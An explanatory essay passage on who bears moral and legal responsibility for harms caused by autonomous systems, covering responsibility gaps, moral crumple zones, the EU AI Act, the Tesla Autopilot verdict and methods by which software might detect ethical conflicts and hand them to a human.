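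Moral responsibility has two stages in this framework. An outcome is attributable to a person who caused it and met the conditions of control and knowledge. Others may then ask them for their reasons. The person is also accountable, and so deserves resentment or punishment, only if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. The nurse should be able to explain why she chose the woman. If she weighed both claims carefully and overlooked nothing she could have known, nobody has grounds to blame her for the man's death. An organisation can therefore keep people responsible for a system's decisions without designating someone to take the blame.

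### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues apply the four senses to a fictional accident. A crewless cargo vessel is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is heading for a crewed ship, but the connection fails before they can change its course. The vessel's own systems detect the loss and take over. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The collision-avoidance system uses a neural network trained to classify obstacles, which cannot identify the ship in time, so the system does not trigger a change of course or speed. The ship's crew expect the vessel to follow the international collision rules, and by the time they realise that it won't, it is too late to get out of its way. Several of the crew die in the collision.

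The remote operator had a duty to steer the vessel away but could not do so. Their failure to send a signal is part of the causal chain, but it is not morally attributable to them because they could not have sent one. Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have done something else, such as warning the other ship. If they could have warned it and did not, they may share the blame for the deaths, because an operator who loses control of a system can still have a duty to warn the people it endangers.

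The vessel's owner has a weaker case for denying responsibility. It could have had the cameras cleaned, and it probably foresaw that dirty lenses would make a collision more likely when the vessel sailed autonomously. On those assumptions, the deaths are attributable to the owner, and it is accountable for them if it failed in its duty to inspect and maintain the equipment.

The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install. Unless somebody there acted under duress, it could have decided otherwise, so the open question is what it could foresee. A network that learns from examples will eventually encounter a scene it cannot classify. The manufacturer might have known this in general without realising that the weakness could kill people. How much remaining uncertainty a manufacturer may accept is partly for regulators to decide, but Porter and colleagues leave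 regulators out of their diagrams to keep the diagrams readable.

An inquiry would also have to establish whether the communications provider maintained its service adequately, whether the sensor maker allowed for constant exposure to salt water, and whether the technology company that developed the collision-avoidance software considered the weather in which it would have to work. The software was the immediate cause of the crash, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can have only tasks, not moral or legal duties, so the inquiry cannot end with the software.

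Porter and colleagues expect that the dead sailors' families may prefer to sue those who designed, made or maintained the cameras, even if others were more at fault. Dirty cameras are easy to explain to a court, but tracing a neural network's failure to a particular person or company can be extremely complicated. In Porter and colleagues' model, the successful claim is for product liability against the vessel's manufacturer.

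The example shows how to conduct an inquiry but not who would lose a real case, because Porter and colleagues assume that each of these parties had a legal duty. Their framework also identifies who shares responsibility but not how much each party has. They mention several ways of measuring causal weight but leave open whether a larger causal contribution should mean more blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

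Some philosophers think that an inquiry of this kind can end with nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), traces their conclusion to a demand for control. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over the events that led to it, including after those events had begun.
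2. Once a self-learning system is acting by itself, no person controls what it decides.
3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, when such a system's decision causes harm, nobody is morally responsible.

In a true responsibility gap, nobody deserves a reprimand, so the chapter's conclusion is stronger than a complaint that the culprit is hard to find. The chapter compares that complaint to stepping in chewing gum on the street, where somebody dropped the gum and deserves a reprimand but is long gone.

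The chapter argues that a person can be responsible without having continuing control. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew about the risk, were able to weigh it, and chose to drive. An officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. People who use an autonomous weapon or a self-driving car cannot predict a particular accident, but they know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

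This reply works well against the demand for continuing control but is less convincing about whom to blame. The chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit, such as the commander who deploys the weapon or the occupant of the car. In these examples, the user also chose to take the risk. But the hospital chose the bed program, not the nurse, so most of the responsibility for that risk lies with the hospital as the owner.

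Taking a risk is not always wrong. Everyone who drives endangers other people a little, and a driver with epilepsy deserves blame only if the danger was unreasonable. The argument therefore shows that someone must answer for the decision to use a system, but not whether that decision was bad. Even on the chapter's account, a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

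Another reply is that designers, operators and owners each control part of what happens, even if none of them controls the whole. The chapter describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a light that might have alerted the captain. Several people clearly bear some responsibility, though it is hard to work out how much each bears. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

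The vessel collision has the same structure, with a neural network added. A defender of the responsibility gap could answer that in some accidents every contributor took reasonable care. Nobody would then deserve blame, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no computer, and people do not usually think those accidents undermine morality.

Someone could also accept the whole argument and still ask why it matters, since the worry depends on an unstated premise that society needs somebody to punish. The chapter considers two reasons for thinking so. One is prevention, but a programmer who corrects a hiring algorithm that ignores women's applications may prevent a repetition without anyone being punished. The other is that punishment affirms the victim's worth, but according to the chapter, a community can do that in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

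Neither answer is fully satisfying. A programmer needs a duty to correct the algorithm and a reason to do it promptly, and the prospect of blame is one common reason. People also hold funerals for those who die of old age, so a funeral honours the dead without expressing that anybody wronged them, which is what the chapter takes punishment to express. However, the chapter claims only that prevention and respect do not by themselves make a responsibility gap a moral tragedy, and it allows that a gap could sometimes be a real problem.

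### Can a machine take a share?

The remaining premise is that the system cannot be morally responsible. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) challenges it by redefining responsibility as a role within a system of people and technology, instead of a trait of an individual, so that people and artificial agents can share it. The paper proposes this because machines sometimes act at a speed and scale that people cannot supervise. Its example is software by Basti and Vitiello that learns ethical guidelines and uses a formal logic of obligations to assess its decisions.

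Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that responsibility stays with the people who design machines and delegate to them. He distinguishes delegated agency, which people authorise and limit for a purpose, from moral agency, which requires intention, an understanding of moral norms, and accountability. Machines, he says, have only delegated agency. He supports this with old stories about artificial guardians. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, had a limited task and one fatal weak point. The clay Golem of Jewish folklore obeyed under certain conditions, and people could override it. Radanliev concludes that the danger in such arrangements comes more from people giving up their responsibility than from the machine's independence.

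The stories illustrate this pattern but cannot prove that machines lack moral agency. That part of the conclusion follows largely from Radanliev's definition, which he acknowledges is more restrictive than some others. The handbook chapter offers a more direct reason. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if praise, blame or punishment can affect them, and current machines feel nothing. The chapter does not rule out that this could change.

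Part of the disagreement is about words. Porter and colleagues already accept that a machine can have tasks, and a role that it performs well or badly may be little more than a task. The practical danger is treating responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that any share assigned to the program reduces someone else's. Even if the bed program "shares responsibility" for the man's death, the hospital still has to explain why it bought the program, and the engineers still have to explain how they built it. Whatever its part is called, the program cannot compensate the family or decide out of regret to do better next time.

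### What each party answers for

Designers are responsible first for the ethical conflicts they could foresee. The handbook chapter argues that developers of autonomous systems have to think about undesirable effects even more carefully than other engineers do, because they often cannot predict the systems' individual decisions. The designers of a bed-allocation program, for example, can foresee that two patients might need the same bed, so they have to decide whether the program will detect such a conflict and what it will do about it.

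Designers are also responsible for what the operator sees. If the screen shows both patients' diagnoses but not that the man's blood pressure is falling, the designers are partly responsible for the nurse not knowing about it.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI systems, including a small health care software firm, a multinational consultancy and a large vehicle company. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but that their development practices did not take it into account. Most could describe steps they had taken to limit harm, such as removing functions that made a system unpredictable, but they felt that users were then responsible for staying safe. Doctors, for instance, had to make their own informed decisions about the system's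 output.

The same developers thought that users did not much need to know how the systems worked. One said of the staff in paper plants, "we don't feel that they really need to know, either". Another was unsure how to make clear to users that the information was not always reliable, and admitted having hardly spoken to them. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that this view conflicts with passing responsibility to users, who cannot judge a system's suggestions without understanding it. Developers who make operators responsible must also give them enough knowledge to exercise that responsibility.

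Six interviews are too few to show how common this attitude was, and practice may have changed since 2019. The developer of the health care system was an exception and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of its users, perhaps because a patient coming to harm is easier to picture than a factory receiving poor advice.

Owners answer for the conditions in which people use the system. The hospital decides how many nurses are on duty, what else they have to do, and how long the program waits for a reply. If managers praise nurses for clearing the emergency department quickly and question them whenever they overrule the program, the hospital discourages the careful judgement it claims to rely on. Above all, the owner chooses to deploy the system and can stop using it after learning of a fault. An owner that made intervention impractical cannot excuse itself by pointing out that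 the nurse had the authority to intervene.

Operators are responsible for the cases they can understand and affect. If the nurse has the facts, the time and the authority to choose, she is responsible for her choice and cannot blame the program for ranking one patient above the other. She is much less responsible for routine placements she never sees. She may still have a duty to report problems, as the remote operator may have had a duty to warn the other ship. If she notices that the program keeps sending patients to an understaffed ward and tells nobody, she shares responsibility for the placements that follow.

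One party's fault does not cancel another's. If a nurse is careless with a badly designed screen in an understaffed hospital, the nurse, the designer and the hospital are all at fault.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the operator often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system that they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

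Porter and colleagues explain why operators often get the blame. The operator is usually the last person who could have prevented the harm, so their failure to step in is the easiest cause to see. Organisations also tend to make operators the final safeguard, which makes it tempting to blame them alone afterwards. In the hospital, an investigator would find the nurse's name in the log beside the decision, but no record there of the meeting at which managers cut the number of night staff.

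Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that the company had not built enough protection into the car, lacked a good safety culture, and had not employed engineers with the right safety knowledge. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues say she was certainly negligent, but they object to her being the only party held criminally liable.

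The legal version of the problem is called a "liability sink". In medicine, a doctor who follows a program's mistaken recommendation may bear all the liability, because patients find it easier to sue a doctor than to prove a fault in software. Porter and colleagues mention one study that advised health care organisations to use only tools that present information, not ones that recommend treatment, until lawmakers have revised product liability for AI. Doctors would then be responsible for judgements they had made themselves. But patients would lose the benefit of good recommendations, so the merit of the proposal depends on how often doctors would do better without a program's advice.

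The four criteria for assigning a role can expose a moral crumple zone before anyone gets hurt. An owner can check whether an operator could do what the job description demands. A car that requires its driver to take over the instant it signals fails this test. When a role fails, the owner has to change the job, the staffing or the system.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties in advance. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including programs for triaging emergency patients, so it could well cover a program that decides who gets a high-dependency bed. Most duties fall on the "provider", which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it under its own authority. These correspond roughly to the designer and the owner.

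Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and to stop the system safely. A provider that gave the nurse a veto but hid the fact that the program had no information about staffing levels would have met only part of the requirement.

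Under Article 26, a hospital, as the deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it had reason to think the system posed a serious enough risk. Neither article places a separate duty on the nurse. The provider and the hospital have the power to make her oversight possible, and the law requires them to do so.

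The duties do not settle who deserves moral blame or who must compensate the man's family. Terms such as "effectively" and "necessary support" also leave room for dispute about how many staff a hospital needs at three in the morning.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital would need to check whether and how the proposal changed the date for its own system.

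### A jury divides the fault

Courts divide responsibility after the harm, and sometimes they have to assign each party a numerical share. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It was the first federal jury verdict on a death involving the system, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. The system limited its own speed to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which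 struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road. He had known before the crash that it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign. About a minute earlier, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He had control and knew his duty, so he was not an innocent operator in a moral crumple zone.

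But the evidence also suggested that Tesla, the designer, shared responsibility. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, yet sounded no alarm about them and did not use its emergency brakes. Tesla stated in the manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but allowed drivers to switch Autopilot on elsewhere. In three months, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting the car into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

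Judge Beth Bloom let the case against Tesla go to trial despite McGee's admissions. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she found his fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because they might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

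The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the two main theories of defective design were that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for and that its methods of keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. Both theories concern terms of use that a hospital or shipping company would normally set for its staff. McGee owned his car and had no such employer, so Tesla was the only organisation in a position to enforce them.

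Tesla's share of the damages was larger than its 33% share of the fault. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reported that the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of that, about $42.6 million. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. Judge Bloom had allowed the jury to consider punitive damages because it could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

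The result also depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. With the same division of fault, a driver or their family would recover nothing in most American states, because the driver was mainly to blame. Tesla's design could be equally defective no matter who sues, so the size of a judgment is a poor measure of a designer's moral responsibility.

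Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict. The company argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that liability would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features that a few reckless drivers might abuse. The plaintiffs' experts had helped this argument by conceding that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have looked for his phone in any car. But a driver who believes that his car will stop for obstacles may look away for longer than one who doesn't. If Autopilot's design encouraged that belief, it is hard to separate McGee's carelessness from Tesla's contribution.

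Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reported. The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists it as pending there. In July 2026, the Chamber, a business lobby, led a coalition that urged the court to throw out the verdict. The coalition objected to the punitive damages and to any legal duty to adopt safety features not yet standard in the industry. If the court struck only the punitive damages, the jury's division of fault between driver and designer would stand.

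## How a system can recognise an ethical conflict

The nurse can answer for the choice between the two patients only because the program passed that choice to her. If it had treated the last high-dependency bed as a routine placement, she might never have learned that there was a dilemma. The program's information layer is meant to detect such conflicts. Engineers have tried several ways to detect them, and all of them miss some.

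### From facts to a flag

In the bed program, the information layer would have to carry out six steps:

1. Gather the facts. One high-dependency bed is free, the man is bleeding, and the woman has pneumonia and has waited nine hours.
2. List the options. The bed can go to the man or to the woman, or staff can move somebody out of the unit to free a second one.
3. Identify the people each option affects, including the patient who would have to move and the ward nurses who would look after whoever misses out.
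4. Compare each option with a list of values and duties, such as preventing deaths, respecting the order of arrival, and not moving people who are still unwell.
5. Test for a conflict, which exists if every option goes against something on that list.
6. Raise a flag and hand the case to the nurse.

Mistakes in the early steps can make the flag wrong. If the program's options don't include moving somebody out of the unit, it may report a conflict that a single transfer would have resolved. If it has no record of waiting times, it may give the man the bed solely because he is in more danger, without alerting anyone.

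Some conflicts do not show up in a list of options. In *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) set out the plans of ETHICAA, a French research project. They wrote that conflicts can arise within an agent's own rules, between the agent and the principles of the larger system it belongs to, between the agent and its human operator, or between several agents serving people whose goals are incompatible. In one of the project's examples, a failing drone has to crash either on an outpost where the operator's relatives are or on a small village. A program that examined only the two crash sites would detect the dilemma, but not the operator's personal stake in it.

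### A triage agent that waits for a tie

The triage experiment by van der Waa and colleagues shows how much depends on the test for conflict. In the hand-over and supervised rounds, the agent scored each patient, starting from 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then adjusted the score using a questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand, which asked whether to prioritise patients by age (above or below 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether they had children. For each stated priority, the agent added 0.25 if the patient fitted it and subtracted 0.25 if not. An answer of "no priority" left the score unchanged. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, a total from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the general ward, and anything lower meant home.

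Suppose a participant prioritises people under 60 and people with children, and has no preference about profession or gender. A father of 45 with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so he goes to intensive care instead of the ward. A childless patient of 79 with the same symptoms scores 1.5 and only just gets a ward bed. If the participant had also prioritised medical staff and the older patient were a retired shopkeeper, the score would fall to 1.25 and the agent would send the patient home.

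If priorities are set in all four categories, the value points can reverse the medical ranking. An average patient who fits all four scores 3 and goes to intensive care, while a severely ill patient who fits none scores 2 and goes to the ward.

The hand-over agent calls the participant only when two patients have the same score and one bed is available. Suppose two severely ill patients differ only in age, and the participant's only stated priority is people under 60. The younger patient scores 3.25 and the older 2.75. If both need intensive care and there is only one bed, the agent makes the decision itself because the scores differ, and presumably gives the bed to the younger patient. The programmed rule is therefore narrower than the hand-over design, under which the agent would refer both patients to the human.

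An odd side effect of the tie test is that the agent is likely to hand back fewer dilemmas to participants who state more priorities. If a participant states none, every score is 1, 2 or 3 and ties are common. If the participant states four, each level of severity splits into five possible totals and ties become rarer.

Van der Waa and colleagues kept the rules simple to make the experiment easier to control. It is harder to defend the rule on the grounds that the participant had already decided such cases in the questionnaire. Ticking "prioritise patients below 60" on a form is very different from deciding that a particular woman of 79 will not get the last bed, and the form included no warning that the answer might decide her case without the participant seeing it.

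A designer could repair the test by having the system rank the patients twice, with the value points and without them. If the points change who gets the bed, or break what would otherwise be a tie, the system refers the case to the human. That would catch the case of the two severely ill patients and that of the father whom the points moved into intensive care. It would not help the woman in the hospital example who has waited nine hours, because the score does not include waiting time.

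### Comparing the verdicts of several theories

A system can judge each option separately under several ethical theories and look at where the verdicts differ, instead of adding values into one score. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) wrote three theories in a form a computer can apply. In their main example, a military drone is on its way to destroy an automated launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it arrives, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

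The model describes the world as a list of facts, each with two opposite values: civilians safe or harmed, drone intact or destroyed, goal reached or not, factory safe or threatened. A decision leads to an event, which changes some of the facts. Each theory then returns a verdict of acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

The utilitarian test considers only results. An option passes if its good results are better, and its bad results less bad, than those of the alternative. Without a ranking of people and goods, the model cannot compare civilians with a factory, so both verdicts are undetermined. Once the designers rank people above goods, sacrificing the drone passes the test and attacking the launcher fails it.

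The deontological test depends on what kind of act a decision is, whatever its results. Bonnemains and colleagues classed both decisions as good, so both pass.

Their last test is the Doctrine of Double Effect, which permits an act that does both good and harm if the act is not bad in itself, the harm is not the means to the good, and the harm is in proportion to the good. Flying into the missile fails because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Whether attacking the launcher passes depends on how the designers compare a set of harms with a set of benefits. It passes if each harm only has to be in proportion to some benefit, because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is in proportion to saving the factory. It fails if every benefit has to justify some harm, because keeping the drone intact does not justify harming anyone.

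| Option | Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly into the missile's path | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Attack the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

A designer could use such verdicts to detect conflicts by having the system raise a flag whenever every option fails under at least one theory. The drone's situation would raise the flag, since the utilitarian test rejects the attack and the double-effect test rejects the sacrifice. Bonnemains and colleagues did not build this detector. They assume that somebody has already identified the situation as a dilemma, and say only that some of their concepts might help a machine recognise one. Developing detection methods was a separate step in the ETHICAA plan.

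A single theory can also rule out every option. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him fails the double-effect test because the act is bad and his death is the means of saving the others. Doing nothing also fails because five deaths are out of proportion to one man's survival.

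The method is more transparent than a single score, since an operator can see which theory a decision failed and why. But whether the system flags a conflict depends heavily on which theories the designers include. Without the double-effect test, the drone's sacrifice passes every test, so the system doesn't ask the operator before the factory loses its protection. With the test, the system flags a conflict because it treats the loss of a machine as a harm like any other, which many people would find strange. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether a machine should be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

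They also assume that the machine has complete and certain information about every option and every effect. In the hospital, nobody knows whether the man's bleeding will get worse, so the program would compare forecasts, and a small change in a forecast could make a conflict appear or disappear.

### Scoring people's reasons in traffic

Behaviour often compromises values gradually, and a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable hides this. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) measures this change continuously in a simulation of an automated car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with one lane in each direction. The car can follow slowly or overtake by briefly entering the oncoming lane, which the simulation's traffic rules forbid. The framework builds on the tracking condition of meaningful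 human control, so it evaluates at every moment how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of three people: a policymaker who wants cars to stay in their lane, the cyclist, and the driver.

The policymaker, the cyclist and the driver each have a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score stays at 1 while the car keeps to its own side and falls as it moves across the centre line. The cyclist's score is a safety value multiplied by a comfort value. Safety falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and comfort falls once the car has spent more than 5 seconds that close. The driver tolerates 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that, while the car remains that close, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the total time in seconds, so at 15 seconds it is about 0.37. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the framework raises a flag.

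Without the framework, the car stayed behind the cyclist until the end of the trip, which took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the car used the oncoming lane to overtake, and the trip took 18 seconds. The policymaker's score dropped during the manoeuvre and recovered once the car was back in its lane.

No person took part in that decision. The flag made the car's planning software look for a new path, and during that search the software can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a forbidden area. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve value conflicts and that choosing among alternatives needs further work. In practice, though, whoever allowed the planner to relax the lane rule, instead of expecting more patience from the driver, had already settled this conflict.

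The system also raises the flag whenever the current path neglects somebody, even if another path would suit everyone, so a flag does not always indicate an ethical conflict. To find a true conflict, the system would have to score the alternatives too and check whether each of them leaves someone below the threshold. Here, staying behind fails the driver and overtaking serves the policymaker less well, so whether there is a conflict depends on how far into the other lane the car has to go.

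With this method, the bed program could warn the nurse early. It could lower a score for the woman with every hour she spends on a trolley and alert the nurse at midnight, when several beds were still free. The threshold would need to be set carefully, because Suryana and colleagues note that a low one delays the reaction and a high one triggers replanning too often. They tested theirs in only one simulated situation.

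### What language models notice

Each of these methods can register only the kinds of fact its designers thought of. A note in the woman's file might say that she does not want aggressive treatment, or a porter might have written that the man is the only carer for a disabled son, but no field in the database holds either fact. Language models can read such notes, so a designer might use one to look for moral issues that nobody has listed.

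The clearest error rates come from Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*. They had models label about 18,000 Reddit comments and 35,000 tweets for moral content, such as appeals to care, fairness or loyalty, and compared the labels with those of human annotators. For the Reddit comments, the results for moral content of any kind included these:

| Model | Moral comments missed | False alarms among the other comments |
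|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 17.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, enhanced prompt | 6.7% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 35.2% | 24.3% |
| Smaller model trained for this task | 22.1% | 22.5% |

With the enhanced prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed far fewer moral comments but flagged most of the harmless ones too. The models were also much worse at identifying which value was at stake. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 53.5% of the comments about loyalty and 69.5% of those about sanctity. A program with that weakness might alert the nurse to a problem without being able to identify it.

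These figures are a rough guide at best. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Skórski and Landowska counted a comment as moral if even one annotator did, so some "misses" were comments that people disagreed about. A comment can also have moral content without describing a conflict.

Other tests give more favourable results, but they do not give rates of this kind. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert people on the short stories that researchers usually use. It warned that these stories overstate the models' ability because irrelevant details have already been removed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) asked eight current models to list the morally relevant features in each of 1,000 moral cases. It then repeated the cases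 with emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chats added, and measured how similar the two lists for each case were in meaning.

The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on what those features were about. In several conditions, a much smaller, older model scored close to the level for unrelated cases, which suggests the measure can detect failure.

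A stable list can still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would look perfectly stable if it always gave the same generic answer. A model that overlooks waiting time in both the tidy and the cluttered version of a case also passes this test.

Researchers also disagree about how to mark the answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and some of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examined the benchmark and concluded that part of its sceptical result came from the wording and coverage of the criteria. It found that current models can identify the moral facts in structured dilemmas and weigh them reasonably, but cautioned that they could still fail where they have to work out for themselves what matters. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026)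 also raises a concern about wording, because it found that large models often overreacted to particular phrases, yet barely changed their judgements in situations where people's judgements shifted a great deal.

In the tests by Skórski and Landowska and by Kilov and colleagues, the researchers told the models to look for moral features. A bed program would have to notice them while matching patients to beds. A designer can partly solve this problem by running a second model whose only task is to search each case for moral issues, but that model will raise some false alarms, which matter more than they first seem to.

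### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Suppose the bed program makes 1,000 decisions, and 20 of them involve an ethical conflict. Suppose also that the information layer detects 90% of conflicts and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary cases. With these invented figures, the program catches 18 of the 20 conflicts and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 decisions. The nurse receives 67 flags, of which 18, or about 27%, are real conflicts. The program settles the two conflicts it missed without her.

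Most of the flags are false because conflicts are rare. Even a small percentage of the 980 cases without a conflict is large compared with the 20 that have one. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 2% while the detection rate stayed the same. If each flag takes three minutes to check, the nurse spends almost two and a half hours on the false ones.

At the rates Claude Sonnet 4 achieved on Reddit comments, the nurse would have far more flags to check. The simple prompt would produce about 378 flags, 16 of which would be real conflicts. The enhanced prompt would catch two more conflicts but produce about 250 more flags. These totals show why a detection rate means little by itself, though they are not a forecast, because hospital records differ from Reddit comments.

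The ETHICAA project proposed to judge detection by the proportion of known conflicts that a system finds, which is 90% in the example. This measure ignores false alarms, so a program that flagged every case would score 100%. It also leaves out conflicts that the testers have not thought of, and they may have the same blind spots as the designers.

The two missed conflicts are also hard to find afterwards, because they are among 933 decisions that raised no flag and look like any other placement. A doctor who reviewed 100 of those decisions at random would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of the two. The hospital would have plenty of evidence that the program interrupts too often and almost none that it interrupts too seldom. If managers respond by raising the threshold, they will get fewer complaints, but more conflicts will go unnoticed.

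### Does recognising a conflict take less moral knowledge?

Van der Waa and colleagues argue that an agent needs a less sophisticated model of human values to recognise a moral decision than to make one. If they are right, designers can build a useful information layer without first teaching a machine to solve moral problems, which is why semi-independent systems are attractive.

A system can plausibly recognise an ethical conflict without being able to resolve it, and the work of Bonnemains and colleagues lends this claim some support. They object to machines that rely on moral rules alone, because contradictory rules leave such a machine unable to decide. But a machine that only has to call a person can use the contradiction as its signal to do so, since it can detect that two ethical theories disagree without knowing which is correct.

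A program can find a conflict only between values that somebody has put into it. The triage agent scored gender but not waiting time, and the automated car tracked its driver's impatience but had no score for people in oncoming vehicles. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has this limit, because designers choose the sensors, select the facts that matter, and decide which of those facts count as good or bad. When designers leave a value out, the operator never learns that the decision raised a moral question about it.

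A complete list of values would not solve this problem, because nearly every decision goes against somebody's interest. The man with the broken hip may have to wait ten minutes longer so that a sicker patient can go first. If the program reported every loss like this, the nurse would get 1,000 flags. Someone has to decide how serious a loss must be before it counts, and that means weighing values against each other, which was supposed to be the operator's task. The automated car's 0.7 threshold and the rule that only a tie goes to the human are both decisions of this sort.

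Recognising conflicts also takes broader knowledge than resolving one. To choose between the two patients, the nurse has to understand deeply the values at stake that night, whereas the information layer has to cover any value that might matter in any case, including those of the patient who refuses treatment and the father with a disabled son. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, points out that careful discussion often changes what people think a case is about. A system that applies weights it learned beforehand can then fail because it "misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place". Yaacov writes about machines that make the decision themselves, but a machine that only looks for conflicts can fail for the same reason.

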